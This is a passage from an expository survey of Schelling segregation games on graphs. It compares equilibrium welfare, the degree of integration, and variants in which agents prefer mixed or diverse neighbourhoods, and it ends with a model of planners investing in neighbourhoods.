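The connecting nodes affect the outer agents' utility far more than the clique agents'. In a very good placement, red agents occupy the clique, its leaves and the hub's leaves, and blue agents occupy the rest, with one connecting node empty. Every outer agent then has only blue neighbours. The clique agents lose little utility from the blue agents on the connecting nodes, because each clique agent has more than 2,000 red neighbours. Welfare is about 8,648.

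The agents this placement depends on get little utility from it. A red agent on one of the hub's leaves has utility 0 and would get 0.91 by jumping to the empty connecting node. A blue connecting agent, whose utility is only 0.09, can then jump to the vacated leaf and get 1, which frees another connecting node for another red agent. The jumps can continue until red agents occupy all the connecting nodes. Each outer agent then has ten red neighbours and one blue one, and welfare has fallen to about 5,214. The resulting placement is the only equilibrium.

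The ratio in this game is 1.66, and it approaches 2 as the construction grows. In balanced jump games with two types, no equilibrium has a ratio above $2n/(n-2)$, which also approaches 2 as $n$ grows. The best equilibrium in a large game of this kind can therefore be about as bad as any equilibrium can be.

Upper bounds that apply only to the best equilibrium are harder to prove. In *Modified Schelling Games*, where agents count themselves in the size of their neighbourhood, Kanellopoulos and colleagues gave what they believed was the first non-trivial bound of this kind for general graphs. It covers games with a single type, in which agents want many neighbours. In these games, the price of stability is between 15/14 and 3/2, while the price of anarchy is $2 - 2/n$. For two types, they proved only a lower bound of 4/3 on the price of stability.

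### Why the gap vanishes for swaps on regular graphs

On a δ-regular graph with no empty nodes, welfare is 2/δ times the number of same-type edges, and every profitable swap increases that number. The placement with the highest welfare therefore allows no profitable swaps, so it is an equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the price of stability is 1 for any number of types.

The proof requires that any swap that benefits both traders also raises total welfare, and this fails on the 42-node tree. The swap that upsets the best placement gives the two traders a total of 2/11, but it breaks up ten same-type pairs of neighbours, and each of those edges was worth more than 1 to the agents at its ends. In jump games, welfare is not proportional to the number of same-type edges even on regular graphs, because empty nodes leave agents with different numbers of neighbours.

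When the price of stability is 1, the agents will stay in the best placement once they are there, but neither they nor a planner is guaranteed to find it.

When the best equilibrium is poor, a planner could try to change the game. *Cities at Play* studies this in a model of separate neighbourhoods where utility depends on how full a neighbourhood is. In one example, two neighbourhoods each have room for everyone, and residents like them best half full. One is slightly more attractive, and in the only equilibrium everybody lives there and gets utility 0.02, although an even split would give 1.01 on average. Raising the other neighbourhood's utility by 0.02 at every level of crowding makes the two equally attractive, and everyone then gets 1.02 in equilibrium.

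The general theorem is less dramatic. It shows that it is always possible to guarantee 10% of the maximum welfare in every equilibrium by raising the utility curves, with the area between the old and new curves equal to 0.81% of that maximum. The proof does not cover overlapping neighbourhoods.

### Counting the agents who meet another type

Welfare in a Schelling game measures how much agents are surrounded by their own type. Agarwal and colleagues introduced the degree of integration (DI) to measure contact with other types. It counts the strategic agents who are exposed, meaning they have at least one neighbour of a different type.

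Sociologists had already proposed many indices of segregation. The best known, the index of dissimilarity, gives the share of one group in a city that would have to move for every district to have the same mixture. A general graph has no districts, and a game may have more than two types. Agarwal and colleagues explain that many older indices need two groups and a highly regular map. They chose a simpler count, the degree of integration (DI), inspired by Lieberson and Carter's 1982 work. Earlier research on Schelling's model typically computed an index after some number of moves. One can also use DI to ask how mixed the agents could have been, and define a price of anarchy and a price of stability by replacing welfare with DI.

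The count is crude because an agent with one neighbour of another type out of eight counts as much as an agent with eight out of eight. It also depends only on immediate neighbours, so a single empty node between two types is enough to make both sides count as unexposed.

A placement with the highest degree of integration is also hard to find. Agarwal and colleagues proved that deciding whether everyone can be exposed is NP-complete, even with two types and no empty nodes. They start from the vertex cover problem, which asks whether some $s$ nodes of a graph touch all its edges. For each edge, they add a new node next to both of its ends, and they make $s$ agents blue and the rest red. The agent on a new node is exposed only if a blue agent is there or at one end of the edge, so exposing everyone requires blue agents to cover all the edges. If the graph is a triangle, one blue agent on a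 corner leaves the opposite edge uncovered, so exposing everyone requires two blue agents.

The difficulty comes from the fixed number of agents of each colour. If a planner could choose those numbers, it would be enough to pick a tree that connects all the nodes and alternate the colours along its edges.

### Games whose only equilibrium is segregated

On a path of five nodes, the only jump equilibrium, up to swapping the colours, is R R _ B B, where no agent is exposed (adjacent to an agent of the other colour). In R B R B _, all four agents are exposed. The integration price of stability divides the largest possible number of exposed agents by the largest number in any equilibrium. Here the denominator is 0, so the integration price of stability of jump games is unbounded.

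Agarwal and colleagues proved the same for any number of types. With three types and two agents of each, the graph is an empty-looking star with three arms of two nodes, seven nodes in all. Everything depends on which node stays empty:

- If an inner node of an arm is empty, the agent at the tip has no neighbours. The other agent of its type, who has utility 0, gains by jumping to the empty node.
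- If a tip is empty, the other agent who shares a type with the agent beside it has some neighbour of another type, and would get utility 1 at the tip.
- If the centre is empty, the agents are stable only when each arm holds two of a kind.

In the last case no agent is exposed, although all of them would be if each type had one agent on an inner node and the other at the tip of the next arm.

In a swap game on a connected graph, complete separation is impossible. No node is empty, so at least one agent of each of the $k$ types has a neighbor of another type, and at least $k$ agents are therefore exposed. At most all $n$ agents are exposed, so the integration price of anarchy is at most $n/k$. A tree reaches this bound. Its root has $k$ branches, each with a middle node and $x-1$ leaves. Each type has $x$ agents, enough to fill one branch, except the first type, which has one more for the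 root. If every type fills a branch, only the agent at the root and the $k-1$ middle agents of the other types are exposed.

The bound falls as the number of types grows, but only because each additional type adds an unavoidable contact between types. With two types, even the best equilibrium on this tree exposes at most two agents to the other type, so the price of stability is also $n/2$.

Take $x = 10$, with 11 red and 10 blue agents. Suppose a red agent is on a leaf next to a blue middle agent. Its utility is 0, so it would trade with any other blue agent who has a red neighbour. To prevent such a trade, the whole other branch would have to match the root's colour, but there are not enough agents of either colour for that. The same argument works with the colours exchanged. Every leaf agent must therefore match its middle agent, which leaves one red branch, one blue branch and a red agent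 at the root.

### Paths and grids allow more contact

These trees are extreme cases. On a path, agents in blocks of two or three are always stable under swaps, because every agent has a neighbour of its own type and none can swap into a position between two agents of its own type. Twelve agents arranged as R R B B R R B B R R B B form an equilibrium with ten exposed agents, while two blocks of six form one with only two.

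Agarwal and colleagues proved that on a path with at least two agents of each type, the integration price of anarchy can reach $n/(2k-2)$, while the price of stability is at most 9/4. The ratio 9/4 arises when one type has only three agents. Three blue agents scattered among many red ones would expose nine agents, themselves and two red neighbours each. In an equilibrium the three must stand together, which exposes only four agents, the two at the ends of the blue block and the two red agents beside them. With many agents of every type, the bound falls to about 3/2, because blue agents in pairs expose two agents each, counting themselves, while scattered ones would expose three.

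Two-type swap games can also have mixed equilibria. A placement is stable if at least half of every agent's neighbours are of its own type, because two agents swap only if their shares of own-type neighbours add up to less than 1.

In one example, 200 red and 200 blue agents fill a 20 by 20 grid with opposite edges joined and eight neighbours per node. If each colour fills ten adjacent columns, 80 agents are exposed to the other colour. If the colours alternate in stripes two columns wide, all 400 are exposed, and each has five neighbours of its own colour and three of the other. Both placements are equilibria, so a planner who wanted every agent to have contact with the other colour could propose the stripes, and nobody would have a profitable swap.

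### Efficient and segregated at once

The stripes are worse by the agents' standard, with a welfare of 250 compared with 370 for the two halves. The table shows both measures for the swap games above.

| Graph | Placement | Equilibrium? | Social welfare | Exposed agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of 42 nodes | Best for welfare | No | 40.6 | 4 |
| Tree of 42 nodes | The only equilibrium | Yes | 31.4 | 12 |
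| Tree of 21 nodes | One colour per branch | Yes | 20.4 | 2 |
| Tree of 21 nodes | Everyone exposed | No | 0.6 | 21 |
| Grid of 400 nodes | Two halves | Yes | 370 | 80 |
| Grid of 400 nodes | Stripes | Yes | 250 | 400 |

Inefficiency and segregation are different problems. The equilibrium on the 21-node tree has the highest possible welfare, but it is also as segregated as a placement there can be. The equilibrium on the 42-node tree is inefficient, but it is less segregated than the efficient placement, since it exposes three times as many agents to the other type.

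The two goals do not exclude each other entirely. In a swap game on a connected graph, an agent who is not exposed has utility 1, and an exposed agent with at most Δ neighbours has at most $1 - 1/\Delta$. Adding up over all agents gives

$$n - \mathrm{DI} \;\le\; \mathrm{SW} \;\le\; n - \frac{\mathrm{DI}}{\Delta}.$$

If everyone is exposed, welfare can be at most $n(1 - 1/\Delta)$. This is half of the maximum on a ring and 7/8 of it on a graph with eight neighbours per node. It is harder to determine how much welfare a particular graph permits. In 2020 Agarwal and colleagues left open how to find the placement, or the equilibrium, with the highest welfare for a given degree of integration. They expected the problem to be hard in general and suggested looking for approximate solutions or studying simple graphs.

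### Should the agents' preferences be the standard?

The case for using welfare is strongest on the five-node path. The placement R B R B _ gives every agent a neighbour of the other type but utility 0, while R R _ B B gives every agent utility 1. A planner who ranks the first placement higher has to overrule all four agents to create contact that none of them wants. Welfare also captures losses that the agents themselves would regret, such as when they all remain at utility 0 because no two of them can make a useful swap. The degree of integration does not measure these losses, and it rests on its own value judgement that one neighbour of another type is enough.

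The utility in a Schelling game, however, covers only the composition of a neighbourhood. *Tolerance is Necessary for Stability* (Bilò, Bilò and colleagues, 2022) cites research that links segregation to worse health, higher mortality and poorer socioeconomic conditions. The sum of utilities leaves these out, so a placement can have the highest possible welfare in the game and still be bad for the people it is meant to represent. One can also object that a wish to avoid people of another group should not count in favour of a placement that grants it. Someone who raises either objection can accept the welfare results and still deny that high welfare is a reason to approve of the outcome.

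Bilò and colleagues prefer the degree of integration for a more practical reason. They study agents who want a particular mixture, and this count measures segregation the same way whatever mixture the agents want. The meaning of welfare depends on the utility function, so it cannot be used to tell which preferences lead to more segregation.

They also doubt that real people have the preferences of the basic game. In the General Social Survey, a long-running poll in the United States, 54% of Black respondents in 1982 said they would rather live in a neighbourhood that was half Black and half white, and 14% chose an all-Black one. Later surveys asked all respondents about living where half their neighbours were Black. The share in favour or neutral rose from 57% in 1988 to 82% in 2018.

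The later figures are weaker evidence of a taste for mixing than they seem. Only 33% of respondents were in favour in 2018, so about half were neutral, and neutrality is compatible with the tolerance thresholds that Schelling assumed. The 1982 answers fit a taste for mixing better, although people may not choose homes the way they tell an interviewer they would.

If many people do prefer a mixture, a critic can object to segregation without overruling their preferences. *Cities at Play* cites work by Grauwin and colleagues in which agents who prefer a mixture often end up in stable, segregated placements that are inefficient by those same preferences.

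## What changes if agents want something else?

Modelling people who like a mixture requires a different utility function. Changing the function can create equilibria on graphs that had none and remove them from graphs that always had one. The table gives six utility formulas for a red agent with $f$ neighbours of its own type and $e$ of other types. In the fourth row, $p$ rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the share goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0.

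| What the agent wants | Utility | Alone | One blue and one green neighbour | Those two and two red ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A high own-type share (basic game) | $f/(f+e)$ | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| A high share and many of its own type | $f/(f+e+1)$ | 0 | 0 | 2/5 |
| A high share, counting itself | $(f+1)/(f+e+1)$ | 1 | 1/3 | 3/5 |
| An even mixture, counting itself | $p$ of the share above | 0 | 2/3 | 4/5 |
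| A high share of other types | $e/(f+e)$ | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Many different types | Number of other types | 0 | 2 | 2 |

### Agents who count themselves

Kanellopoulos and colleagues add 1 to the denominator so that agents prefer many own-type neighbours to a few. To a red agent, an empty node next to one red agent is then worth 1/2 and an empty node next to two is worth 2/3, instead of 1 each. Having no neighbours is still as bad as having only neighbours of the other type. The two differ only if the agent also counts itself in the numerator. On the five-node path R B R B _, the blue agent at node 4 would then move to the empty end node, where it would be alone, although it gains nothing from this move in the basic game.

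Either change gives the ten-node tree a swap equilibrium. Again let the root, all of branch 1 and the middle of branch 2 be red, and the other nodes blue. In the basic game, the red agent at the root trades places with a blue agent on a leaf of branch 2. With the extra 1 only in the denominator, the red agent has 2/4 at the root and would have 1/2 on the leaf, so it gains nothing by trading. If agents also count themselves in the numerator, the red agent would gain, but the blue agent wouldn't, because it has 1/2 on the leaf and would have 2/4 at the root. No other pair wants to trade under either formula.

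This doesn't guarantee an equilibrium in general. With two or more types, agents who use the formula of Kanellopoulos and colleagues can still jump forever. Agarwal and colleagues also built games without an equilibrium for self-counting agents, and these games use the formula with both changes.

The extra 1 in the denominator also makes bad jump equilibria worse. In the basic game, an empty node next to a single red agent offers any other red agent utility 1, which limits how badly off red agents can be in an equilibrium. Now it offers only 1/2. Kanellopoulos and colleagues proved that on connected graphs with at least two agents of each type, the price of anarchy is exactly

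$$\frac{2n(n-k)}{n+2}.$$

Welfare is highest if each type fills a clique of its own. Each agent in a clique of $m$ agents has utility $(m-1)/m$, so the clique's total is $m-1$, and the total over all $k$ types is $n-k$. In the worst equilibrium, there are only two blue agents, one at the centre of a star and the other on a leaf, and all other agents are also on leaves. The blue agent at the centre has utility $1/n$, the one on a leaf has $1/2$, and the others have 0.

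With eight red and two blue agents, the best placement has welfare 8 and the worst equilibrium has welfare 0.6, a ratio of 13.3. Under the basic formula, the same two placements have welfare 10 and 10/9, a ratio of 9.

In balanced games the price of anarchy is exactly $2k$, however many agents each type has, whereas in the basic game the worst ratio falls towards $k$ as the types grow. The example of Kanellopoulos and colleagues has four agents of each type. One red agent is at the centre of a star, the other three red agents form a small group with utility 1/2 each, and all the other agents have utility 0. Adding more such groups of three red agents, with more agents of the other types to match, keeps the ratio at $2k$.

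If agents count themselves in the numerator of their utility, each agent's utility is always at least $1/(\Delta+1)$, where Δ is the maximum number of neighbours an agent can have. The price of anarchy is therefore at most $\Delta+1$. This bound holds even when agents of three types swap positions, a case where the price of anarchy is unbounded in the basic game.

### Agents who prefer a mixture

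Bilò and colleagues give agents a single-peaked utility that depends on the share of their own type in their neighborhood, counting the agent itself. Utility is highest when this share equals some Λ strictly between 0 and 1, and it falls to 0 at shares of 0 and 1. The two sides of the peak have the same shape but can differ in width.

Their reason is survey evidence that many people favour half-and-half neighbourhoods, or at least don't object to them. *Variety-Seeking Jump Games on Graphs* adds that the share of General Social Survey respondents whose neighbourhood included people of different races rose from 23.9% in 1972 to 70.6% in 2024. This is weaker support for the model because it measures where people live rather than where they would like to live.

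Bilò and colleagues proved that swaps always end if the peak Λ is at most 1/2 and the numbers of neighbours at any two nodes differ by at most one. Under these conditions, only agents whose own-type share is above the peak swap, and each swap reduces the number of same-type edges, whereas in the basic game on a regular graph each swap increases it.

With a peak of exactly 1/2, trees have equilibria too. On the ten-node tree, one equilibrium has the five blue agents on leaves and the red agents on the remaining nodes. Each blue agent then has one red neighbour and a share of 1/2, the best possible, so none of them will trade.

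With a peak above 1/2, even a ring of six nodes with three agents of each colour has no swap equilibrium. Apart from rotations and reflections, there are only three arrangements, and agents want to leave all of them:

| Ring | Nodes that trade | Own-type share of each trader |
|---|---|---|
| R R R B B B | 2 and 5 | 1 to 1/3 |
| R B R B R B | 2 and 3 | 1/3 to 2/3 |
| R R B B R B | 5 and 6 | 1/3 to 2/3 |

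The last trade leads back to three red agents next to three blue ones. If the peak is at 1/2, shares of 1/3 and 2/3 are equally good, so the agents stop at R B R B R B.

This example depends as much on the assumption that an all-own neighbourhood is worth 0 as on tolerance, the condition named in the title of Bilò and colleagues' *Tolerance is Necessary for Stability*. In the first row, the agents at nodes 2 and 5 leave neighbourhoods of their own type for ones where they are outnumbered two to one. If they liked being outnumbered less than being among their own type, R R R B B B would be an equilibrium, however much they preferred a share of 2/3. The assumption also matters for segregation. Zhang's agents like an even mixture best, but they still separate because they prefer the all-own extreme to the all-other one.

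Jumps are harder to stabilise. In *Single-Peaked Jump Schelling Games*, two red agents and one blue agent on a ring of five nodes have no equilibrium if the peak is at least 1/2:

- **The blue agent is between the two red ones.** Its share is 1/3. It jumps to a node next to only one of them and gets 1/2.
- **The blue agent has one red neighbour.** The other red agent is either alone or next to the first, so its share is 1 and its utility 0. It jumps to the free node beside the blue agent.
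- **The blue agent has no neighbours.** It jumps to a node next to a red agent.

The agents therefore alternate between the first two cases. The blue agent wants to be with one red agent, and both red agents want to be with the only blue one.

These three agents reach an equilibrium on a path of five nodes, at B R R _ _, although the paper extends the claim to paths. The red agent at node 3 would like to be next to the blue agent, but the blue agent is at the end of the path and the only node beside it is taken. Another theorem in the paper guarantees an equilibrium whenever the peak is at least 1/2 and the graph has at least as many leaves as there are agents of the rarer type. A path has two leaves, so with such a peak, a path without an equilibrium would need at least three agents of each colour.

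On regular graphs, jumps can cycle wherever the peak is, so the guarantee for swaps does not extend to jumps. It is also NP-hard to decide whether agents who start from a given placement can reach an equilibrium by improving jumps. This question is arguably more useful than whether an equilibrium exists, because a planner could recommend such jumps one at a time and expect the agents to follow, while moving everyone straight to an equilibrium would require much more coordination.

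When equilibria do exist, they cannot be as segregated as in the basic game. An agent with no neighbour of the other colour has utility 0. If the graph is connected and there were such agents of both colours, one of them could always gain by jumping to an empty node next to an agent of the other colour. In an equilibrium, all agents of at least one colour are therefore exposed to the other, together with at least one agent of that other colour. If the rarer colour has $b$ agents, at least $b+1$ agents are exposed, and the integration price of anarchy is at most

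$$\frac{n}{b+1}.$$

With equally many agents of each colour, more than half of the agents are exposed to the other colour in every equilibrium, whereas in the basic jump game the only equilibrium may be one where no agent is.

If one colour is rare, however, agents who like a mixture may still avoid positions where they would create one for others. Suppose nine red agents and one blue agent live on a star with nine leaves, and one leaf has an extra node attached. With the blue agent at the centre and the extra node empty, all ten agents are exposed. But the blue agent's share is then 1/10, and it can get 1/2 by moving to the extra node. If the peak is at least 1/2, no equilibrium on this graph exposes more than two agents, so even the integration price of stability is 5.

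### Agents who seek other types

A single-peaked utility still rewards having some neighbours of one's own type, but the agents in *Diversity-seeking Jump Games in Networks* want none. An agent's utility is the share of its neighbours who are of other types, $e/(f+e)$, or 0 if it has no neighbours. The model is meant for housing and for teams whose members bring different skills.

Agents who want neighbours of other types have a jump equilibrium on every tree, if none of them is stubborn. The eleven-node tree that has no equilibrium in the basic game has one here, with the five blue agents on leaves of the three branches, the extra leaf at the root empty, and red agents on the other nodes. Every blue agent has utility 1, and the red agents would not gain by jumping to the empty leaf, because its only neighbour is red. The jumps always come to an end if the graph is a path, or if it is regular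 and has one empty node. With stubborn agents, deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-complete, as in the basic game.

Empty nodes put a higher floor under welfare than they do in the basic game. Suppose the graph is connected and all agents are strategic, and take an empty node with $s \ge 1$ occupied neighbours, of which $x_j$ hold agents of type $j$. An agent of type $j$ could get at least $(s-x_j)/s$ by jumping there. In an equilibrium it must already have this much. If there are $n_j$ agents of type $j$, then

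$$\mathrm{SW} \;\ge\; \sum_j n_j\,\frac{s-x_j}{s} \;=\; n - \sum_j n_j\,\frac{x_j}{s} \;\ge\; n - n_{\max},$$

where $n_{\max}$ is the size of the largest type. The other types have at least $k-1$ agents between them, so the price of anarchy is at most $n/(k-1)$. In a balanced game, the bound is $k/(k-1)$, which is 2 for two types but only 10/9 for ten. In the basic game, the worst ratio grows with the number of types, because it becomes harder for everyone to be among their own. Here, more types make it easier for everyone to find neighbours of other types.

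Unbalanced games can still have inefficient equilibria. With nine red agents and one blue agent on a star with some empty leaves, everyone has utility 1 if the blue agent is at the centre. If a red agent is there instead, total welfare is only 10/9, and that agent stays because it would have no neighbours on an empty leaf. Even the best equilibrium is not always optimal, as the price of stability is at least 65/62, or about 1.05.

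A diversity-seeking agent gets utility 1 when all its neighbours belong to one other type, although such a neighbourhood is hardly diverse. A variety-seeking agent instead counts how many other types are among its neighbours. Li, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Diversity-seeking Swap Games in Networks* that swaps between such agents end on every graph, after at most half as many swaps as the graph has edges.

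We can see why by adding up the gains from a trade. Suppose a red agent at node $u$ and a blue agent at a non-neighbouring node $v$ trade places. Each agent's utility is the number of types around its node, minus 1 if its own type is among them. The numbers of types cancel when we add the two gains, because one agent moves from $u$ to $v$ and the other from $v$ to $u$. The total gain therefore comes only from the deductions and is at most 2. Since both agents gain at least 1, both deductions must apply before the trade and neither after it. So each trader had a neighbour of its own type before and has none afterwards, and the trade removes at least two same-type edges and creates none. A similar count shows that neighbours never trade.

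This cancellation needs two movers, so it doesn't work for jumps. *Variety-Seeking Jump Games on Graphs* gives an example on a cylinder, which consists of two rings of equal length with each node also joined to its counterpart in the other ring. The bottom ring holds B G R B G R and never changes. Three more agents jump around the top ring:

| Top ring, nodes 1 to 6 | Next jump | The jumper's utility |
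|---|---|---|
| R B G _ _ _ | Red, from 1 to 4 | 1 to 2 |
| _ B G R _ _ | Blue, from 2 to 5 | 1 to 2 |
| _ _ G R B _ | Green, from 3 to 6 | 1 to 2 |
| _ _ _ R B G | Red, from 4 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| R _ _ _ B G | Blue, from 5 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| R B _ _ _ G | Green, from 6 to 3 | 1 to 2 |

At the start, the red agent has only blue neighbours. At node 4 it would have a green neighbour in the top ring and a blue one below, so it jumps there. The blue agent then has only green neighbours, so it jumps next, and so on round the ring.

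Even so, an equilibrium exists on every cylinder, as well as on every tree and every torus (a grid whose opposite sides are joined). Agents always stop jumping eventually if there are only two types, if only one node is empty, or if no node has more than two neighbours. When there are two types, for example, an agent jumps only if it has no neighbour of the other type and would gain one by moving. Its old neighbours lose nothing, so every jump raises welfare.

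Variety is harder to achieve than a high share of other types. When variety-seeking agents jump to empty nodes on a connected graph, the price of anarchy is of order $n$ in general and of order $k$ in balanced games. If nodes have enough neighbours, the best placement can give agents a utility of up to $k-1$. But an empty node whose neighbours are all of one type gives an agent at most 1, so agents with utility 1 have no reason to move there. When agents swap positions instead and all types are equally large, the price of anarchy is at most $k$ on any graph. On a torus it is also at most $4k/(k-1)$, which is close to 4 when there are many types.

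Li and colleagues also simulated swaps on a torus with two to nine types. Some runs started from a random placement, and others from a placement that agents in the basic game had already segregated. In both cases, agents who wanted neighbours of other types removed most of the segregation. But they rarely produced neighbourhoods with equal numbers of each type, which none of the simulated utilities directly rewards.

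### Age, income and political position

All these formulas treat two agents as either alike or different. *Not all Strangers are the Same*, by Kanellopoulos and colleagues, orders the types and gives agents more tolerance for types closer to their own. An agent's utility is its average tolerance of its neighbours. In the basic game, tolerance is 1 for the agent's own type and 0 for all others. For any tolerance of adjacent types below 1, some graphs have no jump equilibrium.

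*Schelling Games with Continuous Types* replaces types with numbers $t_i$ between 0 and 1 and considers three costs that agents might minimise:

- the average difference $|t_i - t_j|$ from their neighbours, as when people compare incomes;
- the largest difference from any neighbour, as when people mind most about the neighbour whose politics are furthest from their own;
- the share of neighbours who differ by more than a fixed cutoff, as when people want neighbours of roughly their own age.

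If every agent's number is 0 or 1, minimising the average difference from neighbours, or the share of neighbours whose difference exceeds a cutoff below 1, is the same as maximising the share of own-type neighbours. A swap equilibrium may therefore not exist. When agents minimise their largest difference from any neighbour, swaps eventually end on every graph.

To see why the swaps must end, list all agents' costs from highest to lowest. Suppose two agents trade places and both gain, and let $M$ be the higher of their two costs before the trade. A bystander's cost can rise only if one of the traders becomes its neighbour and differs from it by more than any other neighbour does. That trader's new cost is at least as large as this difference and is below $M$, so the bystander's new cost is also below $M$. Nobody's cost rises to $M$ or more, and at least one cost of $M$ falls. The new list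 is therefore lower at the first place where it differs from the old one. This means no list can recur, and because there are only finitely many placements, the swaps must end.

The ten-node tree illustrates the difference. Red agents have the number 0 and blue agents the number 1. In the basic game, there is a placement where the red agent at the root would trade with a blue agent on a leaf of branch 2, raising the blue agent's own-type share from 0 to 1/3. In the same placement, the blue agent now refuses, because it would still have red neighbours at the root and its largest difference would stay at 1. No other pair wants to trade either.

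An equilibrium is also easy to construct by sorting the agents by their numbers, placing the first on any node, and placing the rest in order outwards from there, filling all of one node's neighbours before moving on to the next node's.

When agents jump, whether an equilibrium always exists depends on the cost of being alone. If that cost is 0, an agent who leaves can never raise a former neighbour's cost, and the argument about the sorted list still works. If it is 1, an agent who leaves may isolate a neighbour, who then has the highest possible cost, and some games have no equilibrium.

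Even when stability is guaranteed, the outcome can be bad. The price of anarchy is very high for all three costs, although the price of stability is low on paths and regular graphs. In simulations, agents minimising the average or largest difference became strongly segregated, while agents with a cutoff ended up more mixed.

### Improving neighbourhoods

In *Cities at Play*, by Gairing, Vetta and Zhao, a planner makes places more attractive without changing what people want. The model has separate neighbourhoods and, like the network allocation games of Deligkas and colleagues, doesn't divide residents into types. There are so many residents that one person's move has a negligible effect. If neighbourhood $i$ has population $x_i$, each resident there has utility $f_i(x_i)$, and welfare is the sum of $x_i f_i(x_i)$ over all neighbourhoods. Each $f_i$ is concave (it never bends upwards) but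 may rise and then fall, so a neighbourhood can have too few residents to support shops and schools, or so many that it is crowded.

A small improvement can create the lopsided city described earlier, in which everyone crowds into the slightly better of two neighbourhoods and has utility 0.02. Suppose the two are identical at first, so the population splits evenly and everyone has utility 1. If the planner raises utility in one by 0.02 at every level of crowding, residents of the other start to move there. Utility then falls in both neighbourhoods as one gets more crowded and the other emptier, but the improved one remains slightly better until the other is empty. The paper compares this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes all journeys slower.

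Targeted improvements avoid this outcome, and the 10% guarantee mentioned earlier is one case of a general theorem. Let opt be the highest possible welfare before any investment, and let the area between the old and new utility curves again be the cost. For any target ε between 0 and 1, investments with a total cost of at most

$$0.81\,\varepsilon^2 \cdot \mathrm{opt}$$

can ensure that every equilibrium has welfare of at least $\varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{opt}$. Paying residents enough to reach the same welfare would typically cost an amount proportional to ε, which is much more when ε is small.

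The shape of concave curves makes such a saving plausible. A nonnegative concave curve can be below a fraction ε of its peak height only near its two ends, over at most a fraction ε of its width. Raising those parts to that level adds an area of at most $\varepsilon^2/2$ times the product of the curve's peak height and its width.

The return is greatest for modest targets. If the target is a tenth of the optimum, an investment of \$100 million secures welfare worth about \$1.2 billion. Securing half of the optimum may cost about 20% of the optimum, so the guaranteed welfare is only about two and a half times the investment. If the existing equilibria already exceed the target, the theorem guarantees no gain. A cleverer choice of investments can't do much better in general, because in some cities any investment that secures $\varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{opt}$ in every equilibrium costs at least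 $0.12\,\varepsilon^2 \cdot \mathrm{opt}$.
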